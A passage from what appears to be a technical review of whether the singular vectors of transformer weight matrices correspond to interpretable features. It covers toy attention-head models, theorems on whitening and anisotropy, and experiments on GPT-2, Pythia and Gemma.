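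Results from newer language models are mixed. Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, decomposed the unembedding matrix rather than the OV or MLP matrices. In GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, punctuation and words such as "and", "the" and "to" scored highest on the first singular vector. In Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, the highest-scoring words were English words in pre-nineteenth-century spelling, with the long s that looks like an f. Miyashita infers that Gemma's training data contained a lot of historical text. But Miyashita examined only the highest-scoring end of each vector, and the vector's arbitrary sign determines which end that is. The archaic words could be the rare end of a frequency axis like those in GPT-2.

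The pattern has exceptions. In *From Weights to Concepts*, Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) decomposed the OV matrices in the last four image-encoder layers of CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a shared space. One head's first singular vector matched phrases for shades of red, and another's matched phrases about winter. The top singular vectors can also be meaningful when the matrix describes how a model processes one particular text. In *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, Golden (2025) found that many of the top vectors of such matrices translated into words related to the most likely next token. This result applies to single predictions, not to the weights in general.

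### How much of a vector the words describe

Words with related meanings tend to have similar embeddings, so a singular vector can give an equally coherent list of words whether it matches a single feature or averages several related ones.

A list can also look coherent when most of the vector has nothing to do with its theme. GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions and 50,257 tokens. Suppose for simplicity that all token vectors have length 1 and that unrelated ones point in random directions. A singular vector's closest unrelated token would then typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.15 with it. If the vector has a cosine similarity of 0.2 with each of ten animal words, those words will fill the top of its list. Yet if the animal words have dot products of 0.5 with one another, only about 7% of the vector's squared length lies in the space they span. The remaining 93% could be a mixture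 of many other features.

An experiment by Millidge and Black suggests that the loss is also considerable for real token vectors, which are not random. They converted the top tokens of a singular vector back into a direction and compared it with the original vector. The cosine similarity was about 0.5, so the tokens accounted for about a quarter of the vector's squared length. They were unsure of the cause, and the conversion itself may have caused some of the loss.

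A token's score is the length of its vector times the component of u in that vector's direction, so the ranking is biased toward tokens with long vectors, which can appear in many lists. In *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, Elhelo and Geva (2024) warn of this bias when interpreting whole OV matrices. They selected the tokens on which a head acts most strongly relative to the length of their vectors, then looked at what the head maps them to. In GPT-2 XL, the resulting token pairs had almost nothing in common with the highest-scoring pairs.

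Gentile and colleagues object that a list of nearest matches can miss a combined meaning. If a vector stands for "a red apple" and the only available concepts are "red" and "apple", the vector may seem to mean just one of them. They instead express each vector as a weighted sum of a few concepts. Their algorithm favors concepts similar to those already chosen, which makes the results easier to read. But this preference makes a coherent list weaker evidence that the vector itself has a single meaning.

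People can find themes even in unrelated words. In Miyashita's analysis of GPT-OSS-120B, one vector's list includes "auditor" and fragments such as "evangel", "imperson", "vamp" and "sabot". Miyashita suggests that they share a direction for authority, legitimacy and their subversion, but they seem at least as likely to be an unrelated mixture. In Gemma, the first and fifth singular vectors gave overlapping lists of archaic spellings. These vectors are orthogonal, so one theme does not necessarily correspond to one direction.

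### A stronger control

As a control, Millidge and Black applied their method to random Gaussian matrices and found no semantic structure. This rules out that almost any direction gives a coherent list, but any direction in the part of the space where a trained head operates might still give one. For example, if a head writes mostly into a subspace associated with media, a random mixture of its singular vectors might well give a list about media too.

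A better control would keep the subspace and change only the directions within it. One could randomly rotate the singular vectors ranked 2 to 31 into 30 new orthogonal vectors that span the same space, then translate each vector in both sets into a list of words. People would label the lists without knowing which set they came from. If the original vectors gave readable lists more often, the singular vectors themselves would be special. If both sets did equally well, the themes would be a property of the subspace rather than of the particular singular vectors.

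The rotation should exclude the first singular vector, which would otherwise add common words to all the new lists and put them at an unfair disadvantage. For an MLP matrix, the rotated set also has to be much smaller than the full set, because rotating all 1,024 vectors in GPT-2 medium would produce random directions in the whole residual stream, which is much the same as the Gaussian control.

Nobody appears to have published this test for transformer weights. The closest result is Zobnin's, for word vectors. Zobnin scores the coherence of a direction q as

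Σᵢⱼ (wᵢ·q)(wⱼ·q)(wᵢ·wⱼ)

where the w's are word vectors of length 1 and the sum covers all pairs of words. The score is high when similar words have similar components along q. It equals ‖Fq‖², where F is the frame operator of the word vectors, so the top singular vector of the word matrix has the highest score of any direction. The next singular vector has the highest score among directions orthogonal to the first, and so on. For a matrix of word vectors, then, large singular values go with coherent lists as a matter of mathematics, whether or not the directions are features.

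Zobnin also proves that rotating the whole set of directions leaves their average score unchanged. The same argument applies inside any subspace, so the rotated vectors in the control described above would necessarily have the same average score as the originals. The control therefore needs a different measure. It could use the word-intrusion test, where a person sees a direction's top words plus one that does not belong and has to pick out the intruder. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey, reports that Park and colleagues used this test on word vectors they had rotated to make the axes easier to interpret.

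Another candidate is kurtosis, which is high when a direction affects a few tokens strongly and most others hardly at all. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) compared neurons that earlier researchers had linked to single concepts with random neurons from the same layers. The median concept neuron had a higher kurtosis than 90% of the random neurons in one model and 95% in another. A blend of closely related features could also have high kurtosis, so the measure would help compare the two sets of vectors but would not identify single features.

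The rotated vectors might even be easier to interpret than the originals. *The curse of isotropy* (2023) notes that principal components with nearly equal eigenvalues may be rotated versions of more interpretable ones, and recommends looking for a better rotation within their shared subspace. However, when Zobnin trained the same kind of word-vector model twice on Russian Wikipedia, the leading singular directions had largely the same top words both times, while the original coordinates did not. The leading directions are therefore reproducible in those models, which is necessary but not sufficient for them to be features.

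### Do the words predict behaviour?

Millidge and Black also removed individual singular vectors from a head by subtracting the term σuvᵀ from its OV matrix. On a prompt that called for the word "fire", removing a vector whose list was about fire lowered the log-probability of "fire" considerably more than removing other vectors from the same head. The edits rarely changed the model's overall behavior, apparently because many layers did similar work.

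Millidge and Black also observed that the two ends of one singular vector can have opposite meanings, such as fire and ice in the same head. They suggest that a model can put opposites on one axis because they seldom occur together. This resembles the opposite pairs in toy models, the one arrangement from which SVD can recover both features. But when they removed a different vector, which they associated with ice, "fire" became more likely. Because there was a separate ice vector, fire and ice were not simply the two ends of a single vector.

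These edits were made close to the model's output, where adding a direction changes the logits almost directly. In *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, Manvi and Tajreen (2026) tested how well word lists predict a direction's effect across the layers of Gemma-2-2B. They split each output matrix into blocks of columns, added the top singular vectors of each block to the residual stream, and compared the resulting change in the logits with the scores from the unembedding matrix. For MLP output matrices, the rank correlation was between about −0.03 and 0.07 in the first six layers, between 0.35 and 0.69 in the last few layers before the final one, and 0.91 in the final layer. Word lists from early layers are therefore a poor guide to what a direction does. This suggests another explanation for why lists become more readable with depth. Early singular vectors may be just as meaningful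 as late ones, but later layers transform their effect before it reaches the vocabulary.

Translation into words can work well for whole heads. Elhelo and Geva used the full OV matrix, without SVD, to score how strongly each head implements relations such as country to capital. In Llama-3.1 8B, these scores mostly correlated strongly with what the heads wrote on actual prompts (0.85 for country to capital, but only about 0.45 for some other relations). Removing the heads that scored highest for country to capital reduced accuracy on questions about capitals from 97% to zero, while removing random heads reduced it only to 95%. Reading OV matrices through the vocabulary is therefore informative, but these results don't validate the individual directions that SVD selects within them.

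The record is weaker for single directions. Avrahamy and colleagues tested descriptions of parts of a neuron's weights. They had a language model write some texts that fitted a description and others that did not, then checked whether the neuron responded more strongly to the texts that fitted. In Gemma-2-2B, descriptions based on repeatedly taking the top tokens from the neuron's list did no better than chance. Neurons are not singular vectors, but this result is a reason not to trust lists that nobody has tested on text.

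Millidge reported that he had never had any success applying the method to QK matrices, and suspected that attention often depends on syntax instead of meaning. Some heads, for example, attend to whatever token followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. There is no reason for such a head's singular vectors to favour particular words, even if the vectors have a clear function. Franco and colleagues do report matches between features and the singular vectors of QK matrices, but they look for features in the model's activations and not in its vocabulary.

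## Why training can align an attention head's singular vectors with features

The SVD does not make singular vectors match features, so any match has to come from training. Franco and colleagues studied how this could happen in a toy model of an attention head, whose trained parameters show both the features and the singular vectors. They found that the head's top singular vectors turn towards the pair of features that matters most for attention, while other features become orthogonal to that pair. The evidence that the singular vectors turn this way is fairly strong. The change in the other features may need conditions that a language model does not meet, and without that change only some of a head's singular vectors can match features.

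### An autoencoder with an attention head

The model builds on the autoencoder that Elhage and colleagues used to study superposition. An input is a list f of N feature strengths. Each strength is zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise is a random number between 0 and 1. The model compresses the list into a vector of D numbers, r = Wf, where column wᵢ of W is the direction of feature i. It then estimates the strengths as ReLU(Wᵀr + b), where b is a list of learned offsets. The reconstruction loss is the squared error.

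Franco and colleagues treat each compressed vector as a token and add an attention head. The head computes the score rᵀΩs for a query token r and a key token s, where Ω is its QK matrix. A softmax turns the scores of all the keys into attention weights that add up to 1.

The experimenters choose a matrix T that defines what the head should attend to. If the query has feature strengths f and the key has strengths g, the target score is the sum of Tᵢⱼfᵢgⱼ over all i and j. Setting T₀₁ = 1 and every other entry to zero means the head should attend when feature 0 is in the query and feature 1 is in the key. The attention loss is the cross-entropy between the head's attention weights and the weights the target scores would give. The total loss is the reconstruction loss plus λ times the attention loss. The features and the head train together, so each can adapt to the other.

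### One pair, then twenty

Without the head, 20 features in 10 dimensions settled into ten opposite pairs on perpendicular axes. This arrangement is isotropic, so an SVD of W could not have recovered even the axes. Franco and colleagues then added the head, with features 0 and 1 as the only pair of interest. After training, Ω had a single large singular value, whose left singular vector matched w₀ and whose right singular vector matched w₁. Both features had become orthogonal to all the others, which left 18 features in the remaining eight dimensions.

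A larger run had 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 pairs of interest, with target scores falling in steps of one from 26 to 7. All 40 features of interest aligned with singular vectors, and the singular values followed the target scores. The features of interest were again nearly orthogonal to the other 60, which therefore shared little more than ten dimensions.

The SVD of a head can therefore recover individual features even when the SVD of the whole feature matrix cannot. W contains every feature, often at similar strength, while Ω contains only the features that the head uses, with a different weight for each pair. The weights must differ because two orthogonal pairs with the same target score would have equal singular values, and the SVD could not separate them. In every run with several pairs that Franco and colleagues report, the target scores differ, so they did not test this case.

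### The order of events in training

The attention loss is lower when the score w₀ᵀΩw₁ is large and the scores wᵢᵀΩw₁ for all other features i are small. These scores are the dot products of Ωw₁ with each feature, so training should pull Ωw₁ towards w₀, and likewise Ωᵀw₀ towards w₁. Applying Ω and then Ωᵀ to w₁ therefore gives roughly a multiple of w₁, which makes w₁ approximately a right singular vector of Ω.

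Franco and colleagues tracked this process in a run with 20 features, 10 dimensions and four pairs of interest. The top left singular vector reached its final position around step 1,500 of 10,000, while the feature it came to match hardly moved. The second singular vector kept shifting until about step 4,000, and then the query feature of the second pair abruptly changed direction. The other pairs followed in order of their target scores.

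Theoretical work on transformers gives some reason to expect this order. Boix-Adserà and Littwin (2023), in *Transformers learn through gradual rank increase*, prove that, in one architecture with small initial weights, the rank of the weight change grows in stages, by at most one per stage. Chen and Luo (2025), in *From Condensation to Rank Collapse*, analyse a one-layer transformer that also starts from small weights. Its query and key matrices barely change at first. Once the rest of the network has settled, the two matrices grow mainly along their top singular directions, and approach rank one if a single singular value dominates. Both results help explain why a head might learn one pair at a time, but neither shows that the directions it learns are features.

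### Why the other features move away

Franco and colleagues suggest that features become orthogonal because this lowers the reconstruction loss. That cannot be the whole explanation, since the same loss produced opposite pairs when there was no head. Opposite pairs add little reconstruction loss, because the ReLU removes the negative value that one feature produces in the other's output. But they harm the head, because a token that contains both features at equal strength has no component along their shared axis, so the head cannot detect either. The attention loss probably stops a feature from pointing opposite to another, and the reconstruction loss then determines where it points instead.

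Theorem 3 in the paper analyses a small version of this situation. There are two query features x₁ and x₂ and two key features y₁ and y₂, all of length 1. The matrix Ω is fixed, and its top singular vectors already equal x₁ and y₁. Only x₂ and y₂ can move. The loss is the attention loss plus an interference penalty (μ/2)(y₁·y₂)². Let A_min be the lowest attention loss that any x₂ and y₂ can achieve, and A⊥ the lowest they can achieve with y₂ orthogonal to y₁. At the minimum of the total loss,

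(y₁·y₂)² ≤ (2/μ)(A⊥ − A_min)

If orthogonality costs the head nothing, the right side is zero and y₂ must be orthogonal to y₁.

The penalty treats opposite features as just as bad as identical ones, unlike the toy model's ReLU. The attention loss can also make features orthogonal without any penalty. When the query is x₁, the scores of y₁ and y₂ differ by σ₁(1 − y₁·y₂), where σ₁ is the top singular value. If the target difference is σ₁, y₁ and y₂ must be orthogonal to achieve it.

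A harder problem is that the toy features have to suit only one head, whereas in GPT-2 small, 144 heads and 12 MLP layers share the residual stream. A feature that is orthogonal to the features one head uses may overlap with those another head uses. If the features can't move, a head's singular vectors can fail to align with several pairs of features, even when the features as a whole are isotropic. For example, suppose a head gives equal weight to two pairs, and the two query features are 60° apart, as are the two key features. Its singular vectors then lie along the sum and difference of the features on each side, as they do for two overlapping features in a feature matrix. If one pair had much more weight than the other, the singular vectors would match only that pair.

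### Theorem 1 and whitening

The main theorem concerns a single pair of interest, and the features stay fixed. A query token is a sum of features x₁, …, x_N, each of which appears with probability p. A key token is a similar sum of features y₁, …, y_N. All the features have length 1, and the head should attend when x₁ is in the query and y₁ is in the key. Let F_X and F_Y be the frame operators of the two sets, which the paper calls Gram matrices. The QK matrix that minimises the expected attention loss is then

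Ω* = α(F_X⁻¹x₁)(F_Y⁻¹y₁)ᵀ

where α is a positive constant. This matrix has one non-zero singular value, and its singular vectors point along F_X⁻¹x₁ and F_Y⁻¹y₁. Franco and colleagues call these the whitened features.

Whitening rescales a space so that a set of vectors spreads equally in every direction. It normally replaces a vector x by F^(−1/2)x. If one whitens both a feature x₁ and a token r and then takes their dot product, the result is

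(F^(−1/2)x₁)·(F^(−1/2)r) = (F⁻¹x₁)·r

A head that reads along F⁻¹x₁ therefore whitens and compares in a single step.

In two dimensions, suppose that F is the diagonal matrix with entries 4 and 1, so the features are more crowded along the first axis. If x₁ = (0.6, 0.8), the whitened detector is F⁻¹x₁ = (0.15, 0.8), which is less sensitive to the crowded axis. It is about 26° from x₁, an absolute cosine similarity of 0.90. A detector along x₁ would respond to a feature at (1, 0) with 60% of its response to x₁, while the whitened detector responds with only 21%. The response to a feature at (0, 1) rises from 80% to 110%, but few features lie in that direction.

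So a singular vector can be the right direction for detecting a feature without being the direction in which the model represents it. Multiplying the singular vector by F reverses the whitening and recovers (0.6, 0.8). In a language model, this requires estimating F, and hence the features, which is less convenient than using only the weights.

By the corollary to Theorem 1, the singular vectors match x₁ and y₁ exactly if the features are isotropic, because F⁻¹ then changes only the length of a vector. Isotropy is therefore the ideal condition for the SVD of a head with one pair of interest, even though it makes the SVD of a feature matrix arbitrary.

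### How much the theorem proves

The three-step proof compares the head with a "teacher", a second head whose QK matrix is fixed and whose attention weights are the training target.

1. The cross-entropy is lowest when the head's attention weights equal the teacher's on every input, apart from cases with probability zero.
2. Two sets of scores give the same softmax only if they differ by a constant, so the differences between keys must be the same for both heads.
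3. The tokens vary in every direction, so only one matrix reproduces all these differences, and that is the teacher's.

None of these steps uses the form of the teacher's matrix, so the same proof would show that training recovers the teacher's QK matrix whatever its singular vectors are. The whitened features appear in the conclusion because Franco and colleagues define the teacher as the rank-one matrix built from them.

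Their definition is sensible. Ideally, the head would give the pair (x₁, y₁) a score of 1 and every other pair a score of 0, but when there are more features than dimensions, usually no QK matrix can do this. The teacher's matrix, with α = 1, comes closest in the least-squares sense. For example, if x₁ belongs to one of ten pairs of opposite features, the whitened detector gives ½ for x₁ and −½ for its opposite, instead of 1 and 0.

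The toy model trains on target scores that come directly from the feature strengths, not from this teacher. The head may be unable to match those scores exactly, in which case the theorem does not determine the best matrix. The toy runs are therefore better evidence that training aligns singular vectors with features than the theorem is. The theorem is more useful for predicting how the alignment should fail when features are anisotropic.

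### Anisotropic features

Theorem 2 puts a limit on that failure. Write F_X = (N/D)(I + E_X) and F_Y = (N/D)(I + E_Y), where the E matrices describe the departure from isotropy. The anisotropy ‖E_X‖ is the largest absolute eigenvalue of E_X. If both anisotropies are below ½, the angle θ between each top singular vector and its feature satisfies

sin θ < τ/(1 − τ), with τ = 4‖E_X‖‖E_Y‖ + 2‖E_X‖ + 2‖E_Y‖

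as long as τ is below 1. The proof applies Wedin's theorem to the difference between Ω* and the ideal matrix x₁y₁ᵀ.

If both sides have the same anisotropy c, then τ = 4c² + 4c, and the theorem applies only when c is below about 0.21. The theorem bounds the sine of an angle, so the bound is informative only when it is less than 1, which requires c to be below about 0.11. At c = 0.05, the angle is less than about 15°.

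Features in language models appear to be far more anisotropic than this. Franco and colleagues estimated the anisotropy from sparse autoencoders for the residual stream of GPT-2 small, each with a dictionary of 24,576 directions. It ranged from 10 to 55 across layers. An anisotropy of 55 means that the features' squared overlaps with the most crowded direction add up to 56 times the average over all directions. Dictionary directions are only a stand-in for the model's features, but the estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of about 50 or more for Theorem 2 to apply.

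Since the theorem wasn't informative in this range, they ran a simulation with 20 fixed features in 10 dimensions. Eight features, forming four pairs of interest, began on separate perpendicular axes. The other 12 formed six opposite pairs in the remaining plane. They chose the features' lengths to make the whole set isotropic, then stretched it along one random direction to produce anisotropy values of up to 50. At each value, they trained only the head, with five random directions. The mean absolute cosine similarity between the features of interest and their best-matching singular vectors stayed above 0.75. Reversing the whitening improved the match considerably, as Theorem 1 predicts.

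This is encouraging, but 0.75 is less impressive than it sounds, because the simulation scores each feature by its best match among all ten singular vectors. A random direction in ten dimensions would score about 0.61 on average against any ten orthogonal directions. The measure also allows one singular vector to be the best match for several features. Suppose two features of interest start out orthogonal, each with a cosine similarity of 0.32 to the stretched direction, which is typical in ten dimensions. At an anisotropy of 50, their absolute cosine similarity to each other becomes 0.83, and a singular vector halfway between them (after flipping one feature's sign if necessary) would score 0.96 with both. A stricter measure would match each feature to a different singular vector, as the paper's other robustness tests do.

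The simulation also covers a mild kind of anisotropy, produced by a single distortion of initially orthogonal features. Features in a language model may crowd into several directions and overlap in more complicated ways. Franco and colleagues call their study preliminary and say that some singular vectors in real models may align with these crowded directions rather than with individual features.

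### Dense features

The robustness tests use p = 0.52 by default, so about ten of the 20 features are active in each token. These inputs are far from the sparse ones that encourage superposition. Franco and colleagues also varied p from 1 down to 0.02 and found alignment until p fell to about 0.038. Alignment failed there because the pairs of interest occurred too rarely. At p = 0.02, a given pair appears in less than 1% of inputs.

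That failure may have more to do with the length of training than with geometry. The singular vectors aligned later in training when features were rarer, and a language model trains on far more data than the toy model did in its 10,000 to 80,000 steps. Alignment also held across two orders of magnitude of λ, several context lengths, five random seeds, and head dimensions from 4 to 10.

The number of features is a more serious limitation. The toy model tests used 10 to 30 features in 10 dimensions, or at most three per dimension, while the GPT-2 dictionaries have 32 per dimension. If a head uses only a few features and the others do not interfere much, its singular vectors might still align with the features it uses, but the tests have not shown this.

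### Rotary positions

Many current language models use rotary position encoding, which splits a head's query and key vectors into two-dimensional pieces and rotates each piece by an angle proportional to the token's position. Each piece rotates at a different speed. The attention score then depends on the distance between the query and key tokens, so the head effectively has a different QK matrix for every distance rather than a single one.

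Franco and colleagues added this encoding to a toy head with five rotating pieces and a context of 16 tokens. Three pairs of interest had fixed target scores, while the target score of a fourth rose and fell with distance at the speed of the second-fastest piece. In the SVD of the QK matrix for distance zero, all four pairs aligned with singular vectors. Training had placed the fixed pairs in the three slowest pieces, where rotation changes the score least, and the fourth pair in the second-fastest piece.

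The fourth pair can align with singular vectors because its score has a simple form. If the head maps the two features to parallel vectors in one piece, a rotation by angle θ multiplies their score by cos θ. At distance zero there is no rotation, and the pair contributes a single term xyᵀ like any other pair. The experiment did not include a feature whose score depends on distance less regularly. Such a feature might need several pieces, and thus several singular vectors.

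### More pairs than the head can separate

Franco and colleagues also tested a head that had to use more pairs of features than it had pairs of singular vectors. With 20 features in 10 dimensions and a head of dimension 5, they increased the number of pairs of interest from five to ten. The pairs with the highest target scores still aligned one to one with the top singular vectors. Nearly all the other pairs shared the singular vector with the smallest singular value. The same happened in a model twice the size.

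With ten pairs, about four of the five singular vectors on each side matched individual features, but six of the ten pairs had no singular vector of their own. The head does not separate these six, so it may attend when the query feature of one pair meets the key feature of another. In this experiment, a large singular value indicates an individual pair of features, and the smallest indicates a mixture. But the experimenters had ranked the pairs by target score beforehand, and the least important pairs were the first to lose their own singular vectors. If many pairs mattered about equally, there would be no obvious set to leave out.

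An independent toy model gave less clear-cut results. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) trained an attention head to find the one token in a context of 16 that shared two hidden variables with the query. Each variable had several independent components, and fixed random matrices embedded them in a 32-dimensional space. When the head had at least as many dimensions as the variables had components in total, each query component interacted mainly with its counterpart in the key. With fewer dimensions, different components interacted with one another, even across variables. The components were equally important by design, which may be why the mixing was not confined to a few of them. Lee and colleagues did not test whether the singular vectors of the QK matrix matched the components. Separate interactions would not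 guarantee a match, because equally important components can lead to nearly tied singular values.

A head can even store far more pairs than it has dimensions without merging any of them. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (Adler, 2025) constructs such a head for m items, each of which has its own axis and should attend to one other item. Every item gets a random signature of d entries, each +1 or −1. An item's key is its own signature, and its query is the signature of the item it should attend to. The correct pair scores d, while wrong pairs score on the order of √d, so a head whose dimension grows with the logarithm of m can separate them all. Because m is much larger than d, the singular values of this QK matrix are nearly equal and a typical singular vector mixes many items, so SVD would recover none of the head's features even though the head works well.

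Which arrangement training produces may depend on how many features are active at once. In Adler's construction, each token contains a single item. In the default toy model of Franco and colleagues, a token contains about ten features, so random signatures would add a lot of noise, and separate directions for the most important pairs are safer. If features were sparser, overlapping signatures would add less noise. The overload experiments varied the number of pairs and the model size but not the feature density, so they do not show whether the top singular vectors would still match individual pairs when features are rare.

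## Tests on attention heads in trained language models

Researchers have tested the singular vectors of attention heads mainly on one task, indirect object identification. The model reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary", the name that occurs only once. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues worked out which heads of GPT-2 small do this. Duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has occurred before, inhibition heads reduce the mover heads' attention to that name, and mover heads attend to the other name and copy it to the output. Later researchers could therefore examine the singular vectors of heads whose function they already knew. Heads are numbered by layer and then by position within the layer, counting from zero, so head 9.9 is the tenth head in the tenth layer.

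### One direction between two heads

An earlier head can affect a later one by writing to the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues had proposed a score in 2021 for how strongly two heads are connected in this way:

C = ‖W₂W₁‖ / (‖W₂‖ ‖W₁‖)

Here W₁ is the earlier head's OV matrix, W₂ is the matrix through which the later head reads, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, tried this score on GPT-2 small and found that pairs of heads known to interact did not reliably score higher than random pairs.

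They then replaced W₁ with one singular component σuvᵀ at a time. The singular value cancels, leaving ‖W₂u‖/‖W₂‖, so the score depends on the direction u but not on the size of σ. This gave a much clearer signal. In inhibition head 8.6, one of the 64 components scored five standard deviations above the average for its connection to mover head 9.9. The other inhibition heads also had one dominant component each, and duplicate-token head 3.0 had two that matched the inhibition heads. The method failed for connections in which the later head reads the signal through its keys, where no component stood out.

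Merullo and colleagues tested whether the model uses these components by removing them and measuring the change in an inhibition score, which is the mover head's attention to "Mary" minus its attention to the first "John". Removing the best-matching component from a single inhibition head usually lowered the score by 7 to 14%, although removing the one in head 7.3 made little difference.

In a second test, each inhibition head kept only one of its 64 components. The inhibition score fell from about 0.7 to 0.3 when that was the best-matching component, and to 0.04 when it was the one with the largest singular value. The largest singular value was thus a very poor guide to which component mattered. The components that mattered still had fairly large singular values, ranking seventh in head 7.9, third in head 8.6, second in head 8.10, and second and third in head 3.0. Since the matching score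 ignores size, all five would rarely rank in the top seven of 64 by chance.

The component in head 8.10 also has a specific meaning. Merullo and colleagues replaced the head's output with a multiple of that component's output direction, so that nothing the head had read could influence the result. Moving one way along the direction made the mover head avoid the first name in the sentence, and moving the other way made it avoid the second, regardless of which name was repeated. Random heads did not have this effect, nor did a component with a different function. The direction therefore represents the position of the name to avoid, not the name itself. In the open model Pythia-160M, they found an inhibition head that also communicates mainly through one component, the third largest.

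Longer lists complicate this interpretation. In another task, the model reads a list of objects, then the same list in a different order with one object missing, and has to name the missing object. Moving along a single component's direction could steer the mover head only to the first or last object. To reach the objects in between, Merullo and colleagues had to combine the components of three inhibition heads. In the resulting three-dimensional space, each list position occupied its own wedge-shaped region, though these regions began to break up at around nine or ten objects. Setting the three components to suit the correct answer's position raised accuracy on lists of three objects from 64% to 86%.

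So the singular vector that seemed to be a feature for "first or second" is one axis of a larger representation of list position. Each head writes along its own axis, and an SVD of one head would not reveal the other two axes.

### Several functions in one head

A head may also do several things at once. In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) decomposed all the QK, OV and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small and gave each singular direction a mask, an adjustable number between 0 and 1. They trained the masks to keep the model's predictions close to the original while pushing as many masks as possible towards zero. For the OV and MLP matrices, they replaced whatever the masks suppressed with activations from an altered prompt, so that later layers still received realistic input.

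Besides the indirect-object task, the tests included two others. In one, the model completes "So David is a really great friend, isn't" with "he" or "she". In the other, it completes "The treaty lasted from the year 1314 to the year 13" with a number above 14.

| Task | Directions removed | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, masked model | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 91.3% | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
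| Pronoun | 96.8% | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Later year | 95.2% | not applicable | not applicable | 0.33 |

The pronoun result is strong. The exact-match score on the year task is low, but that task has many correct answers, so a different year isn't necessarily a mistake.

Ahmad and colleagues report that the trained masks preserved the model's predictions better than keeping the directions with the largest singular values or keeping a random selection of directions. This is further evidence against singular-value size as a marker, but the comparison favours the masks, because only they were fitted to the task. The comparison also doesn't show that singular vectors are better than other directions. Testing that would require training masks on a randomly rotated basis as well.

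The masks also kept few directions in the MLP layers. But Ahmad and colleagues interpret only directions in attention heads, so the MLP result shows that these tasks need few MLP directions but doesn't show what those directions represent.

The main example is the QK matrix of mover head 9.6. The first singular pair gives the first token a score 20 to 25 times as large as those of the other tokens. The seventh separates names (about +3.5 on average) from verbs such as "went" and "gave" (about −4.4). The 28th gives high scores to names, especially at their first mention. The masks for these pairs were 0.53, 0.64 and 0.97, so the pair with the smallest singular value of the three mattered most for the task.

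Some of these descriptions are too neat. The 28th pair gives "and" a score of 2.9 to 3.9, which is higher than the 2.07 it gives some repeated names, so it responds to more than names. In head 9.9, the first and seventh pairs both pick out the first token. One feature may be spread over both, or the two pairs may respond to different things that the description doesn't distinguish. In head 10.0, the 20th pair favours the indirect object, as described, in only 54 to 59% of cases.

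In the year task, the 31st pair in head 9.1 gave its highest score to the two digits of the starting year in every prompt, and the third pair did so in 99.8% of them. The 26th pair did so in 91%, but its mask was almost zero, so a direction can respond to the right token without being needed for the task.

In the OV matrices, a component with a large singular value and a list of feminine words does not always distinguish women from men. The most striking example is the top component of head 11.7, which has a singular value of 22 and a word list consisting of "herself", "her" and "she". Its activation averaged 0.755 in sentences about men and 0.774 in sentences about women, and its mask was close to zero. The top component of head 10.9 has a similar list and a singular value of only 9, but its activation averaged −0.27 for men and +0.65 for women, and its mask was 1. The component in head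 11.7 may raise the probability of feminine words in general, but it does not help the model choose a pronoun.

Ahmad and colleagues then replaced the activations of the gender-related directions with their averages from sentences about the other gender. This changed the prediction from "he" to "she" in 83.5% of cases, but from "she" to "he" in only 4.7%. Multiplying the change by five reversed every prediction. The unamplified result is more informative because it shows how much these directions contribute at their normal strength. They account for most of the preference for "he" but much less of the preference for "she". The amplified result shows little about the model because the edit directly changes the final residual vector, where a large enough push towards "she" would always make the model predict it.

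### Splitting up an attention score

These experiments search for useful singular vectors by trial. A different approach starts from what should happen to attention scores if singular vectors match features. As before, the score of a query token r and a key token s is a sum over the singular pairs of the QK matrix Ω:

rᵀΩs = Σₖ σₖ (r·uₖ)(vₖ·s)

If r is a sum of features wᵢ with strengths fᵢ, and s is a sum of features wⱼ with strengths gⱼ, this expands to

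rᵀΩs = Σₖ Σᵢ Σⱼ fᵢ (wᵢ·uₖ) σₖ (vₖ·wⱼ) gⱼ

Suppose each feature the head uses matches one singular vector and is orthogonal to the rest. The term for features i and j is then large only if the query contains feature i, the key contains feature j, and the two match the left and right vectors of the same singular pair. Most tokens contain only a few of the features a given head uses, so only a few values of k should contribute much, a pattern called sparse attention decomposition. In a language model, we can compute the terms of the first sum without knowing the features, which we would need to know to observe the terms of the second.

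Softmax attention depends only on the differences between the tokens' scores. With m key tokens, the relative attention on token j is therefore its score minus the average score of the other m − 1 tokens. Relative attention splits up in the same way as the score, with s replaced by token j's vector minus the average vector of the other key tokens. It is positive whenever the head gives token j more than an equal share, 1/m, of its attention.

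Both ideas come from Gabriel Franco and Mark Crovella, who used singular vectors in papers of 2024 and 2025 to trace circuits, the chains of heads that carry out a task. If three singular pairs produce a head's preference for a token, only three directions in each token affect that preference, which greatly narrows the search for the earlier part of the model that put the information there. Franco and colleagues report that these directions were often interpretable and that the 2025 paper showed they affect performance. That paper also found singular vectors that are almost identical across several heads. Since each head has its own SVD, this suggests that the direction has a role in the model beyond one matrix, although it could also be a direction that many features share. Franco and Crovella assumed in both papers that singular vectors match features, and the 2026 study set out to test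 that assumption.

### Sparsity in Pythia and GPT-2

In their toy model, Franco and colleagues found that the decomposition became sparse during training, but only for tokens that contained features the head was trained to attend to. They then looked for the same pattern in Pythia-160M, using 130 checkpoints from its training. They gave the model one prompt about Simon and Andrew at a restaurant and examined 12 heads that earlier work had linked to the task. For each head, they used the pair of tokens that its role in the circuit depends on.

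They measured sparsity with

S = (average of |cₖ|)² / (average of cₖ²)

where the c's are the contributions of the singular pairs to relative attention. S is 1 if all contributions have the same size, and 1/64 if only one of 64 is non-zero. Averaged over the heads, it fell during training, much as it did in the toy model. Not every head became strongly sparse, which Franco and colleagues suggest may be because some heads use more features.

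They also counted the fewest singular pairs whose contributions add up to at least the full relative attention. In the trained Pythia model, the count was typically one to four. For GPT-2, they averaged the count over 128 prompts with different names, objects and sentence patterns. It varied with the head's role but was small in most cases.

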